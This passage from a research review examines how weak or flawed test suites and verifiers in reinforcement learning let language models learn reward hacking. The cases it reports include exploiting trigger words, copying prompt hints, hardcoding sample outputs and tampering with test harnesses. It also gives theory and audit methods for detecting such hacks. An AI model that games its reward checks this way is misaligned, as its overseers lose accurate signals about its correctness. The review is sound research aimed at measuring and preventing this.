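Whether false positives do more harm than false negatives depends partly on whether we compare them at equal error rates or at equal numbers of errors. At a success rate of 10 percent, wrong programs outnumber correct ones nine to one, so an FPR of 20 percent misjudges 18 percent of all programs, while an FNR of 20 percent misjudges only 2 percent. If both verifiers misjudge 2 percent of all programs, the advantage gap is 3.01 with false positives and 2.95 with false negatives. A single random false positive is therefore no more harmful than a single false negative, even for a weak policy. False positives do more damage at equal rates because a weak policy writes many more wrong programs than correct ones, which leads to more false positives than false negatives.

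Whether a developer should make tests stricter or more lenient depends on which errors the change removes and which it adds. A stricter suite that lowers the FPR by ten points can be worth a larger increase in the FNR on problems that the policy rarely solves, but the same change would slow learning on problems that it usually solves.

This reasoning holds only for random errors. The models in *AceReason-Nemotron* scored between 38 and 59 percent on LiveCodeBench before any training on code, depending on their size and whether they had first trained on mathematics. If their success rates on the training problems were similar, both kinds of random error should have slowed learning about equally, and neither should have caused a sudden drop. In the experiment with judges, Qwen3 8B started at a similar test pass rate, 49 percent, but the smaller judge did far more damage than random flips did.

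In both cases, the errors depended on what the program contained, so the policy could learn to write more of the programs that the verifier wrongly accepted. A low error rate doesn't rule this out. In arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that a verifier with a lower initial false positive rate can lead to a worse policy than one with a higher rate, if its false positives all push the answers in the same direction.

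## When does training amplify a flaw in the tests?

Training amplifies a recurring flaw in the tests when the policy already writes some wrong programs that pass because of it, and those programs become more common faster than correct ones do. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic, where Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a verifier and recorded what the models learned. A newer theory gives a condition for this amplification and proves that it is impossible to tell from pass and fail results alone which accepted programs are wrong.

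### Why the error rate changes

The rate of a recurring error can drift during training because it is an average over the programs that the policy currently writes.

Suppose a test suite accepts every wrong program whose only bug is mishandling empty inputs, and rejects all other wrong programs. If a tenth of the policy's wrong programs have only this bug, the FPR is 10 percent. If training raises that share to half, the FPR rises to 50 percent and J falls from 0.9 to 0.5, although the tests are the same.

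The FNR tends to fall instead, as the policy switches to correct approaches that the tests accept.

### Planted flaws in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues trained base models (models without instruction tuning) from the Qwen and OLMo families on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. They mainly used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 questions and four answers per question. No question appeared twice, so a model could gain from a flaw only by learning a general habit.

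The table gives the percentage of 500 new sums that each model solved on the first attempt, judged by a correct verifier. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6 percent and OLMo 16.2 percent.

| Verifier error during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
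| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true sum | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100 percent by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. The results were worse, especially for OLMo, when the verifier accepted near misses only above the true sum or only below it.

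The two trigger words led to very different behavior. With "Certainly", Qwen put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote Python-like code and made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. For a sum whose true value was 79.637, it answered −33.054. The "Certainly" model had become less reliable, but given 16 attempts it still solved 90.0 percent of the sums, compared with 91.0 percent after clean training. The "python" model had largely lost the ability to do the task and solved only 4.0 percent given the same number of attempts.

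These patterns held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and, in a shorter run of 250 steps, with the larger OLMo3-32B.

False negatives did much less damage, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. The false negative rate started near 100 percent, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay. A policy can recover this way only if it can find answers that the verifier accepts. If a verifier rejects every answer to some kind of question, the policy gets no signal from those questions.

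### Predicting which flaws do damage

Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage to explain why one word was so much worse than another. They sampled answers from the untrained model, computed each answer's advantage using correct verdicts, and averaged over the answers that contained the trigger. A positive value means answers with the trigger were better than average before training.

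They then tested this measure on three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of 10,240 answers. They trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about 30 with a negative one. In each run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the chosen phrase. The table shows four of the runs.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
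|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrase "to the result" is natural to write when adding numbers. The model learned to write it at every addition and still calculated correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign as "reason step by" but half as common, and it disappeared as the model learned to solve the sums.

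A habit's conditional advantage and its initial frequency are better treated separately than multiplied together. Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two, but the four runs don't fit that rule. The product is negative for both "let me verify" and "reason step by", yet one did no harm and the other destroyed the model. When the conditional advantage is negative, the frequency largely determines whether the habit spreads, and if it does, the policy collapses. When the conditional advantage is positive, even a fairly rare habit can spread, because the model picks it up while learning to answer correctly, but the usual result is a plateau.

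### Flaws that the policy did not exploit

The effect of a flaw can depend on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. But it did worse than the base models when the verifier accepted near misses. Its accuracy collapsed at most of the tolerances tested and stabilized only at 0.01 percent, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers and had little to gain from improving them.

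A trigger that works only some of the time is also less dangerous. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" answers 50 percent of the time, the models didn't exploit the flaw and learned almost as well as with perfect verdicts. At 80 percent, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50 percent to a low conditional advantage, but that number is calculated from correct verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. The difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers that contain the trigger is a more likely explanation. If the trigger always works, both earn 1, so training doesn't reward getting the sum right. If it works half the time, an incorrect answer earns 0.5 on average, while a correct one still earns 1. Flaws in test suites usually resemble the trigger that always works.

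Gupta and Joshi report that using a trusted verifier on every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

### From trigger words to test suites

Unlike these verifiers, a test suite runs the program instead of looking for a word. A wrong program must give the expected output on every test to pass, so one that passes usually does part of the task correctly. Most gaps in test coverage should therefore resemble the near misses or "Certainly" more than "python", which would make a plateau more likely than a collapse. This is an inference, because Egashira and colleagues trained only on arithmetic. They name code generation as a next step.

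Flaws also differ in how widely they apply. "Python" earned a reward on every question, whereas a missing edge case affects one problem. The policy can learn to exploit many such gaps at once only if a single habit, such as ignoring edge cases, works for all of them. *AceReason-Nemotron* describes this as a suspected habit of its model.

Copying sample answers into the code is another habit that could spread across problems. *X-Coder* (2026) trained a model on synthetic competition problems and inspected 700 of its programs for 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Of these, 56 contained copied sample answers and four contained a constant or trivial guess. These 60 programs earned almost no credit for this on the hidden tests, since 59 failed every test and the other also contained a correct general solution.

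Training has not always amplified naturally occurring flaws in code tests. False positives from weak MBPP tests stayed level or declined in Zhang's runs. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, the share of an agent's passing patches that stronger tests rejected stayed at about 19 percent throughout training.

All of these are passive flaws, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes from active gaming of the evaluation. A policy that can tamper with the test harness may learn to do so in most of its rollouts.

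### A condition for growth

The arithmetic results show that some flaws grow and others fade, but they don't give an exact condition. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive one. They divide the policy's programs into three groups, whose probabilities add up to 1:

- **c**, the probability of a correct program
- **w**, the probability of a wrong program that the tests accept
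- **n**, the probability of a program that the tests reject

The assumptions are that the tests stay fixed and never reject a correct program, and that training follows the exact gradient of the probability of acceptance, without sampling noise. The model writes a correct program with probability c and a wrong program that passes the tests with probability w. The probability of acceptance is therefore a = c + w, and the wrong share of accepted programs is s = w/a.

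In the simplest case, there is one problem and one program of each kind, and each program has its own logit, an adjustable number that sets how likely the program is relative to the others. Raising a by gradient ascent increases the correct program's logit at a rate of c(1 − a) and the wrongly accepted program's logit at a rate of w(1 − a). The reward is the same for both, but the policy samples the more common program more often and so reinforces it more. Subtracting the two rates gives:

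d/dt log(w/c) = (1 − a)(w − c)

The wrong share grows exactly when w is greater than c, which means when more than half of the accepted programs are wrong.

For example, suppose that at the start 10 percent of the policy's programs are correct, 20 percent are wrong but accepted, and 70 percent are rejected. Solving the equations shows that the probability of a correct program first rises to about 17 percent, because both kinds of accepted program are replacing rejected ones. It then falls to 6.5 percent by the time the tests accept 99 percent of programs. By then, the share of accepted programs that are wrong has grown from 67 to 93 percent, even though the reward has risen throughout. If the policy instead starts with 20 percent correct and 10 percent wrongly accepted, that share falls from 33 to about 7 percent. On a single problem, GRPO's normalization changes the average speed of learning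 but not this path.

The threshold of one half assumes only one program of each kind. If the policy writes many different correct programs, each with its own logit, the same calculation compares the probabilities of individual programs instead of the totals. A bug that always takes the form of one program can therefore spread from a small share when correct solutions are varied. For example, a buggy program with a probability of 5 percent becomes more likely relative to ten correct programs with a probability of 2 percent each, although only a fifth of accepted programs are wrong.

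### Why shared weights move the threshold

Language models don't have a separate logit for each program. All programs depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others. To cover this case, Moya and colleagues use the gradient of each group's log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that raises the group's probability fastest in relative terms. With these directions written as S_c, S_w and S_n, the equation becomes:

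d/dt log(w/c) = a(1 − a) · [ (S_w − S_c) · (S_c − S_n) + s · ‖S_w − S_c‖² ]

The term on the right, s · ‖S_w − S_c‖², is the "hack bias". It is never negative, and it grows with the wrong share because wrongly accepted programs contribute more to the update as their share rises. This can create a feedback loop in which the wrong share grows faster as it gets larger.

The other term, (S_w − S_c) · (S_c − S_n), is the "leakage" from correct programs to wrongly accepted ones. It is positive if a change that favors correct programs over rejected ones favors wrongly accepted programs even more. If most rejected programs fail because they are long and tangled, training favors short code, and a short program that skips an edge case may gain more than a correct one that handles it. If most fail because they ignore conditions in the problem statement, training favors careful code, which helps correct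 programs more than wrongly accepted ones and makes the leakage negative.

With separate logits and one program of each kind, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2s, so the threshold is one half. Shared weights can raise or lower the threshold.

Moya and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy problem with eight prompts, 48 possible responses to each and four shared weights. The policy started with an acceptance rate of two thirds and a wrong share of 30 percent, which gave a hack bias of 1.2. They then changed only the features of the rejected responses:

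| Initial leakage | Leakage plus hack bias | What happened to correctness as acceptance rose |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2.2 | Fell after a brief rise |
| −1 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| −3 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

With a leakage of −1, the initial threshold is a wrong share of 25 percent. Consistent with this, correctness rose throughout when the wrong share started at 10 percent and fell throughout when the share started at 50 percent.

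The initial FPR was the same in all three rows of the table, so it couldn't have predicted the difference. The equation isn't practical for forecasting with code either, because calculating its terms requires knowing which accepted programs are wrong, and the terms change as the policy does. If acceptance rises fast enough, the policy can write more correct programs even as a larger share of its accepted programs is wrong.

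### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the data training already produces isn't always enough to detect a growing flaw. This data includes every prompt, program, verdict, gradient and weight, but its only information about correctness is the tests' verdicts.

The proof uses two hypothetical runs with the same tests, starting weights and random draws. Every accepted program is correct in the first run, but some are wrong in the second. Both runs sample the same first programs and get the same verdicts, so they make the same update. This repeats at every later step, so the two runs produce identical records. A monitor that uses only these records is therefore as likely to raise a false alarm in the first run as to detect the flaw in the second.

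Knowing that some accepted programs are wrong doesn't tell us which ones. If we divide the accepted programs into correct and wrong ones in any way and then swap the labels, the record stays the same, so any judgment about a particular program is right under one labeling and wrong under the other. No adjustment is guaranteed to help either, because any that makes wrong programs rarer under one labeling makes correct programs rarer under the other.

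This also applies to a KL penalty, because it doesn't control whether the policy moves toward correct or wrong programs. The penalty can still prevent a rare flaw from becoming common. For example, if the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.02, the probability of a wrongly accepted program can differ from the reference model's by at most 10 percentage points.

Like the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the argument pairs situations that look the same to the learner. It assumes that every labeling of the accepted programs is possible. This is a strong assumption for code, because the record contains the problem statement and the programs, and someone who understands both can often find a bug. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out labelings. The proof therefore doesn't rule out code review, but it does show that a rising reward isn't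 enough to establish that a policy is improving.

### Auditing some of the accepted programs

The missing information can come from audits, which check whether an accepted program is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to estimate the gradient of w, the direction that makes wrongly accepted programs more likely, and subtract a multiple of it from the normal update. They call this a raw audit correction. If the estimate is exact and the multiple is 1, the corrected update is the same as the update from training on the true verdicts, because subtracting the gradient of w from the gradient of c + w leaves the gradient of c.

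Auditing a random quarter of accepted programs can give an estimate that is right on average, if each wrong program found counts four times. But every accepted program must have some chance of being audited, and the estimate becomes noisier as that chance gets smaller.

With shared weights, a strong raw correction can also make correct programs less likely. The projected version avoids this by removing the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. At the moment it is applied, acceptance rises as fast as it would without the correction, so the correction raises the probability of correct programs by as much as it lowers that of wrong ones. The correction must still be strong enough to outweigh the push from the tests.

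They tested both versions on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each task gave a rule for replacing digits and asked the model to turn six digits into twelve. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it earned a reward. Before reinforcement learning, supervised training taught the model to produce correct answers, copied hints and answers the verifier would reject. The model then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds, sampling 320 responses in total. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

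| Training | Correct | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction, all audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Raw correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |

GRPO alone made the model copy the hint almost every time. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses prevented this. With the projected correction, that took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 when every accepted response was audited. The projection also made learning faster. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0 percent with the projected correction and 65.6 percent with the raw one. But by the end of training, the raw correction was slightly ahead at every audit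 rate.

The experiment's conditions strongly favored both the flaw and the remedy. Supervised training was designed to teach the model to copy hints, so 56 percent of its accepted responses were wrong when reinforcement learning began. A second set of runs started at 61 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a flaw is rare. Rare flaws would also take many more audits to find, since most audits would find only correct programs.

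The audits were also error-free, because a computer could check all twelve digits. For code, an audit would usually involve running stronger tests or asking a person or another model to review the program. Training would still reinforce any bug that both the original tests and the audit missed.

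## What changes when weak tests are replaced by stronger ones?

In an experiment with repeated runs and an analysis plan fixed in advance, Zhang found that replacing three tests per task with about a hundred made almost no difference to how much a small model learned on short Python exercises. In five other comparisons, on harder problems, models trained with stronger tests reportedly did better, often by about two points. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the stronger tests for the exercises removed some errors but added about as many, while several of the other suites mainly reduced the rejection of correct programs.

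### Three tests against a hundred

Zhang used GRPO to train five pairs of models from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, training each model for 400 steps. Both models in a pair had the same 250 MBPP tasks, random seeds and settings, but different tests behind the all-pass reward. One trained with MBPP's original tests and the other with only the extra tests from MBPP+. Zhang then scored every model on 128 other MBPP tasks and on 164 tasks from HumanEval+, the extended version of HumanEval. The extra tests determined the scores for both models, which if anything favored the model trained with such tests.

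Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the questions, methods and thresholds before the data existed. The central question was whether training with the weaker tests would lower accuracy on new tasks by as much as 1.5 points, and it did not. The models trained with the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead on average, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to +0.74 and a one-sided 95 percent upper bound of 0.75. Zhang notes that the experiment can't reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, so the extra tests may still have a small benefit.

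The gap between the two suites looked much larger during training. The original tests accepted roughly 59 percent of rollouts and the extra tests only 50 percent, so the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward. This extra reward did not come with any measurable difference in skill on new tasks.

A check before training predicted on which tasks rewarded programs would most often fail the extra tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. Across 216 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded training rollouts that failed the extra tests, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 tasks the check flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173.

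The check requires a stronger test suite, so a developer who has only the weak one can't use it. Its main use is to show which tasks need attention, since 18 tasks accounted for about half of the rollouts that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Sixteen samples can also miss a gap, and programs written during training later exposed gaps in 74 tasks where the check had found none.

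Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, again under a plan fixed in advance. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.70, and the differences between flagged and other tasks were 45.6 and 34.4 points. Zhang also trained these two models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, to test whether wrong code becomes more common in longer runs. Neither model showed growth as the plan defined it. This result is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs varied so much that a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

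### Real bugs and faulty extra tests

Zhang's other findings are exploratory, because they come from analyses chosen or revised after the data were available. One is the figure given earlier, that 47.6 percent of the 2,821 rollouts that passed only the original tests had real bugs. Zhang repeatedly refined the rules for excusing a program, and earlier versions gave 68.8 percent and then 59.9 percent. In the replications, the share was 45.4 percent for the DeepSeek model and 62.8 percent for Llama, though Zhang audited the Llama programs least thoroughly. For the DeepSeek model, Zhang had preregistered a share of at least 10 percent as one of the criteria.

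These counts allow a rough estimate of how much the verdicts improved. The 2,821 rollouts were 8.8 percent of all those sampled with the original tests. Real bugs made up 4.2 percent of all rollouts, and the other 4.6 percent were mostly acceptable programs that the extra tests rejected. Suppose that every program the original tests rejected was wrong and every program that passed both suites was correct. The error rates are then:

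- **Original tests:** an FPR of 4.2 / (41.2 + 4.2), or about 9 percent, with no false negatives.
- **Extra tests:** an FNR of 4.6 / (58.8 − 4.2), or about 8 percent, with no false positives.

Both suites have an estimated J of about 0.91. The real values are probably a little lower, since each suite also makes some errors of the kind its estimate leaves out. By this estimate, Zhang's experiment compared two fairly good verifiers that make opposite errors, rather than a poor verifier with a good one. The theory of random error predicts little difference between the two suites when a policy solves about half of its problems.

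Weak tests might still harm performance on particular kinds of tasks. Zhang applied the same check to the held-out MBPP tasks. Models trained with the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher than those trained with the original tests on the 47 tasks it flagged, but only 0.03 points higher on the other 81. However, five tasks accounted for 60 percent of the difference on the flagged tasks, and the DeepSeek model showed the reverse, scoring 1.39 points higher when trained with the original tests. This is weak evidence that gaps in the tests damage performance on similar tasks.

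Most of the errors were already present before training. Zhang examined 11 recurring errors that the original tests rewarded and sampled new programs from the untrained models. For nine of the errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. In the largest category, all 55 buggy programs were different, so training had not made the models converge on a single program.

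Stronger tests can also remove misleading rewards without giving the model correct programs to learn from. On some tasks, every program from the untrained model that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. During training on these tasks with the original tests, some groups had both accepted and rejected programs, but only 14.9 percent of those groups contained a program that passed the extra tests. With the extra tests, every program in most of these groups would fail, so the groups would produce no update.

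Zhang also tested whether language models can spot these bugs by reading the code without running it. When the small trained models had written the programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program above a false positive about 90 percent of the time. On its own programs, it did so only 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, still scored between 59 and 64 percent when each judged the other's programs, so the difficulty seems to come more from the programs than from a judge's bias towards its own work. An audit by a language model may therefore work for a weak policy but fail for a strong one.

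### Better tests for competition problems

Tests for competition problems can go wrong in more ways, because these problems have complicated input rules, large inputs and often several valid answers. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for producing better tests for them. A language model writes programs that generate inputs, including some meant to make slow or careless solutions fail. Up to eight human-written solutions then compute the expected outputs, and the method keeps the outputs on which two solutions agree. The resulting dataset is called HardTests.

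To measure the effect on training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and an all-pass reward on about 5,000 problems, once with HardTests and once with the tests from TACO. They scored each run's best checkpoint from the first 100 steps on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also compared their tests with TACO's on Qwen3-4B. They trained with DAPO on 3,000 problems per run. They sampled 16 tests per problem from each suite, so the number of tests can't explain the result. The scores below are from step 65.

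In RobustTests, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the Zhang of the MBPP experiment) had a language model write nearly correct programs and then tests that break them. They grouped the tests by which faulty programs each one caught, kept a varied selection, and trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Their headline score of 68.4 on LiveCodeBench combines the new tests with the stepwise reward discussed earlier, so the table gives their result with an all-pass reward for both suites.

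| Weaker and stronger tests | Model | Tests per problem | Score with weaker tests | Score with stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO and HardTests | Qwen3-4B | about 52 and 39 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| TACO and Klear-CodeTest | Qwen3-4B | 16 and 16 | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| CodeContests+ and RobustTests | Qwen3-32B | about 40 each | 65.4 | 67.8 |

Scores are first-attempt percentages on LiveCodeBench, but the studies used different selections of problems, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The averages of 52 and 39 tests are for the full datasets. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 38.5 on the problems in the first row and 54.1 on those in the second. Training with TACO's tests made the model slightly worse in one study and clearly better in the other. In the first study, the gap was larger when the model had ten attempts per problem. It then scored 64.8 percent with HardTests and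 57.1 percent with TACO.

CodeContests+, the weaker suite in the last row, was the stronger one when compared with CodeContests, a large dataset whose tests were mostly made by randomly altering existing inputs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced those tests using two language models. One writes a program to generate inputs, and the other writes a program to check that the inputs obey the problem's rules. The paper used DAPO and an all-pass reward to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been trained on examples of reasoning. Replacing the tests raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 95.8 to 96.5 percent on easy problems, from 78.6 to 81.2 percent on medium ones and from 32.9 to 34.0 percent on hard ones.

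The remaining comparison concerns tests that a language model writes in full, including the expected outputs. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a test writer, ATGen. They rewarded it for predicting correct outputs and exposing bugs, and trained it on buggy programs that its earlier tests had failed to catch. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write code with rewards from three 7B test writers: ATGen, an earlier system named UTGen, and an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model. The policy trained with ATGen's tests scored highest on both sets of evaluation problems.

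### Which errors the stronger tests removed

HardTests reduced both kinds of error in a study by He and colleagues, which compared its verdicts with those of official tests or competition websites. On average, TACO's tests rejected 21 percent of the correct programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, while HardTests rejected 8 percent. For programs written by GPT-4o, the rates were 25 and 4 percent.

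Many of TACO's false negatives occur because it compares a program's output with the expected output as text. For example, one problem asks for the quotient of two numbers and allows an error of up to 0.001, but TACO rejects a correct program that prints a different number of decimal places. For this problem, HardTests includes a small program that checks whether the answer is within the allowed error. About a quarter of HardTests problems need a special check of this kind.

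The change in false positives depended on difficulty. The study reports each suite's precision and recall. The number of wrong programs accepted for every correct program in the sample is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. For the hardest problems, this gives:

- TACO: 0.90 × 0.822 / 0.178 = 4.1
- HardTests: 0.95 × 0.441 / 0.559 = 0.75

Both suites judged the same programs, so the FPR fell by about four fifths. On the easiest problems, the same calculation gives 0.03 for TACO and 0.05 for HardTests. HardTests accepted slightly more wrong programs on these problems, and its advantage came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones.

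For CodeContests+, the main improvement was also in false negatives. Wang and colleagues found that a third of the generated tests in the original dataset broke the problems' input rules. When they ran 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90 percent of the correct submissions on more than 4,000 of the problems. With an all-pass reward, almost every group of sampled solutions to such a problem fails completely. DAPO discards these groups and samples others in their place, so a model that trains with the original tests would learn from far fewer problems. Part of the gain from better tests may therefore come from having more usable training data.

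The change in error rates is less clear for Klear-CodeTest. Fu and colleagues report that their tests accepted 91.4 percent of correct programs and rejected 87.8 percent of wrong ones, compared with 89.1 and 84.3 percent for the generated tests in CodeContests. But they counted a program as correct only if it passed all the suites compared, so every suite should accept all the correct programs. This makes the reported acceptance rates hard to interpret. The comparison also doesn't include TACO's tests, which the weaker training run used.

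RobustTests probably lowered the false positive rate and may have raised the false negative rate. Qwen3-32B passed the new tests less often than simpler versions of the suite. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the new tests catch more wrong programs, but faulty tests would also lower the pass rate, and about a tenth of the tests were invalid. The training problems were those that the model solved in 20 to 90 percent of attempts according to the CodeContests+ tests. This selection excluded problems on which those tests reject everything, so the gain is more likely here than in the other comparisons to come from fewer false positives.

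The ATGen suites differed mostly in false negatives. ATGen predicted the correct output for 74 percent of its tests, compared with 32 percent for UTGen and 27 percent for the ordinary model. It also exposed a bug with a correct test 37 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for UTGen and 14 percent for the ordinary model. With the ordinary model's tests, the training reward soon leveled off at about 0.7. The reward was the average of the pass rate and two scores for correct formatting, so if the policy had perfect formatting, it was passing only about a tenth of the tests. This experiment therefore compares mostly correct tests with mostly incorrect ones, a much larger difference than in the other experiments.

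### Why the gains differ

The original MBPP tests had less room for improvement than TACO's weaker competition tests. In Zhang's audit, about 7 percent of the programs the MBPP tests rewarded had real bugs. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct programs that passed TACO's tests, 39 percent were wrong on average, and 82 percent were wrong on the hardest problems. TACO's tests also rejected many correct programs, which the original MBPP tests seem to do rarely. Replacing TACO's tests with HardTests should therefore raise J substantially, whereas replacing the original MBPP tests with MBPP+ left it about the same.

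The MBPP experiment also involved little training, even though it ran for 400 steps. If 2,821 rollouts were 8.8 percent of the total, the five runs with the original tests sampled about 32,000 programs, or 6,400 each. That is 16 programs per step, enough for two groups of eight, so each of the 250 tasks came up about three times per run. A persistent test error therefore had few chances to reinforce a particular bug. The Klear-CodeTest experiment used about 133,000 programs per run in 65 steps, assuming its batch size of 128 is measured in problems.

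Less training also produces a smaller gain, so weak tests can take fewer points away from it. In the MBPP experiment, accuracy on new tasks rose by only about two points with either suite. At the upper bound of 0.75 points, the weaker tests would have removed about a third of the possible gain. In the Klear-CodeTest experiment, the score rose by 5.0 points with the stronger tests and 3.2 with the weaker ones, a loss of 36 percent. Zhang therefore couldn't rule out a proportional loss almost as large as the one Fu and colleagues observed, though Zhang's best estimate is much smaller, at about a tenth.

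Difficulty probably matters for another reason. Competition programs must be fast as well as correct, and small tests don't detect slow ones. He and colleagues found that 30 percent of the wrong programs by language models failed because they exceeded the time limit. In their example, a program adds up the distances from every node of a tree to its root by walking each path separately. It is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain. A policy that learns to write the simplest slow solution can collect rewards from weak tests on many problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* describes a suspected habit of this kind, whereas the gaps in MBPP's tests are more often specific to one task.

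Model size doesn't clearly explain the pattern. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and showed the smallest effect, but the 4-billion-parameter model gained about as much as the 32-billion-parameter ones. This comparison is weak because the tests, problems and training methods also differed. None of the experiments trained models of several sizes on the same harder problems.

### Single runs by the tests' own developers

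The gains on competition problems are less certain than Zhang's result. In all five comparisons, the group that developed the stronger tests also ran the experiment and reported a single score per suite, with no estimate of variation between runs. Zhang had no test generator to promote and used five seeds per suite.

A difference of two points can arise by chance in a single run. On the 105 problems used to evaluate HardTests, the 2.5-point difference in first-attempt accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems. He and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own past solutions and scored it on the same problems. The model scored 36.0 after training on solutions that passed their tests, 34.0 on solutions that failed, and 32.8 on a random mixture. The mixture should have scored between the other two, so differences of one or two points on this benchmark may be due to chance. The 7.6-point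 difference with ten attempts, or eight problems, is more convincing.

Some comparisons also changed more than the tests. Fu and colleagues removed the problems that the model never solved according to each run's own test suite, so the two runs may have trained on different problems. Wang and colleagues say that both of their runs used the same problems, and that the run with the new tests used a subset on which those tests were at least 90 percent accurate in both directions. If both runs used this subset, the selection favored the new tests, because it required only those tests to be accurate.

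The RobustTests study provides a partial check on two of its rivals. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with five suites of about 40 tests per problem. With an all-pass reward, the LiveCodeBench scores were:

- 65.3 with tests made by the HardTests method
- 65.4 with CodeContests+
- 65.8 with tests that a language model wrote directly and a reference solution then corrected
- 66.2 with CodeContests-O, a newer suite that uses feedback from correct and incorrect programs
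- 67.8 with RobustTests

The methods behind HardTests and CodeContests+ thus gave no advantage over the simplest method. This doesn't refute their earlier gains, which were over TACO and the original CodeContests. In this experiment, all the suites took their expected outputs from reference solutions, and problem selection had removed the worst cases. The result suggests that once expected outputs are mostly right, more elaborate ways of choosing inputs add little, with RobustTests as a possible exception. The evidence for that exception comes from a group with an interest in the suite. Removing either of RobustTests' two main components lowered the score by about one point, which is consistent with a real effect but could also be chance.

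All five comparisons favor the stronger tests, which is some evidence that stronger tests help. But a group whose new tests made no difference would have had less reason to publish.

### Repairs to whole software projects

For larger software tasks, most of the evidence concerns the tests rather than what models learn from them. Rajan's (2026) audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, also covered R2E-Gym, another collection of repair tasks, with similar results. As Zhang reports, Rajan found that models in 134 public submissions had inflated pass rates on the tasks with weak tests. This could reflect bugs that the tests miss, but the audit involved no training, so it can't show whether weak tests teach models to write patches with such bugs. Rajan proposed training on repaired and unrepaired versions of the same tasks with equal computation, and Zhang then applied this design to MBPP.

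The comparison of original and cleaned SWE-Gym tasks, described earlier, comes closer to such an experiment for code repair. But the cleaned set removed faulty tasks instead of giving them better tests, so the two sets differed in their problems as well as in the accuracy of their test results.

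## Can the training objective be corrected for known error rates?

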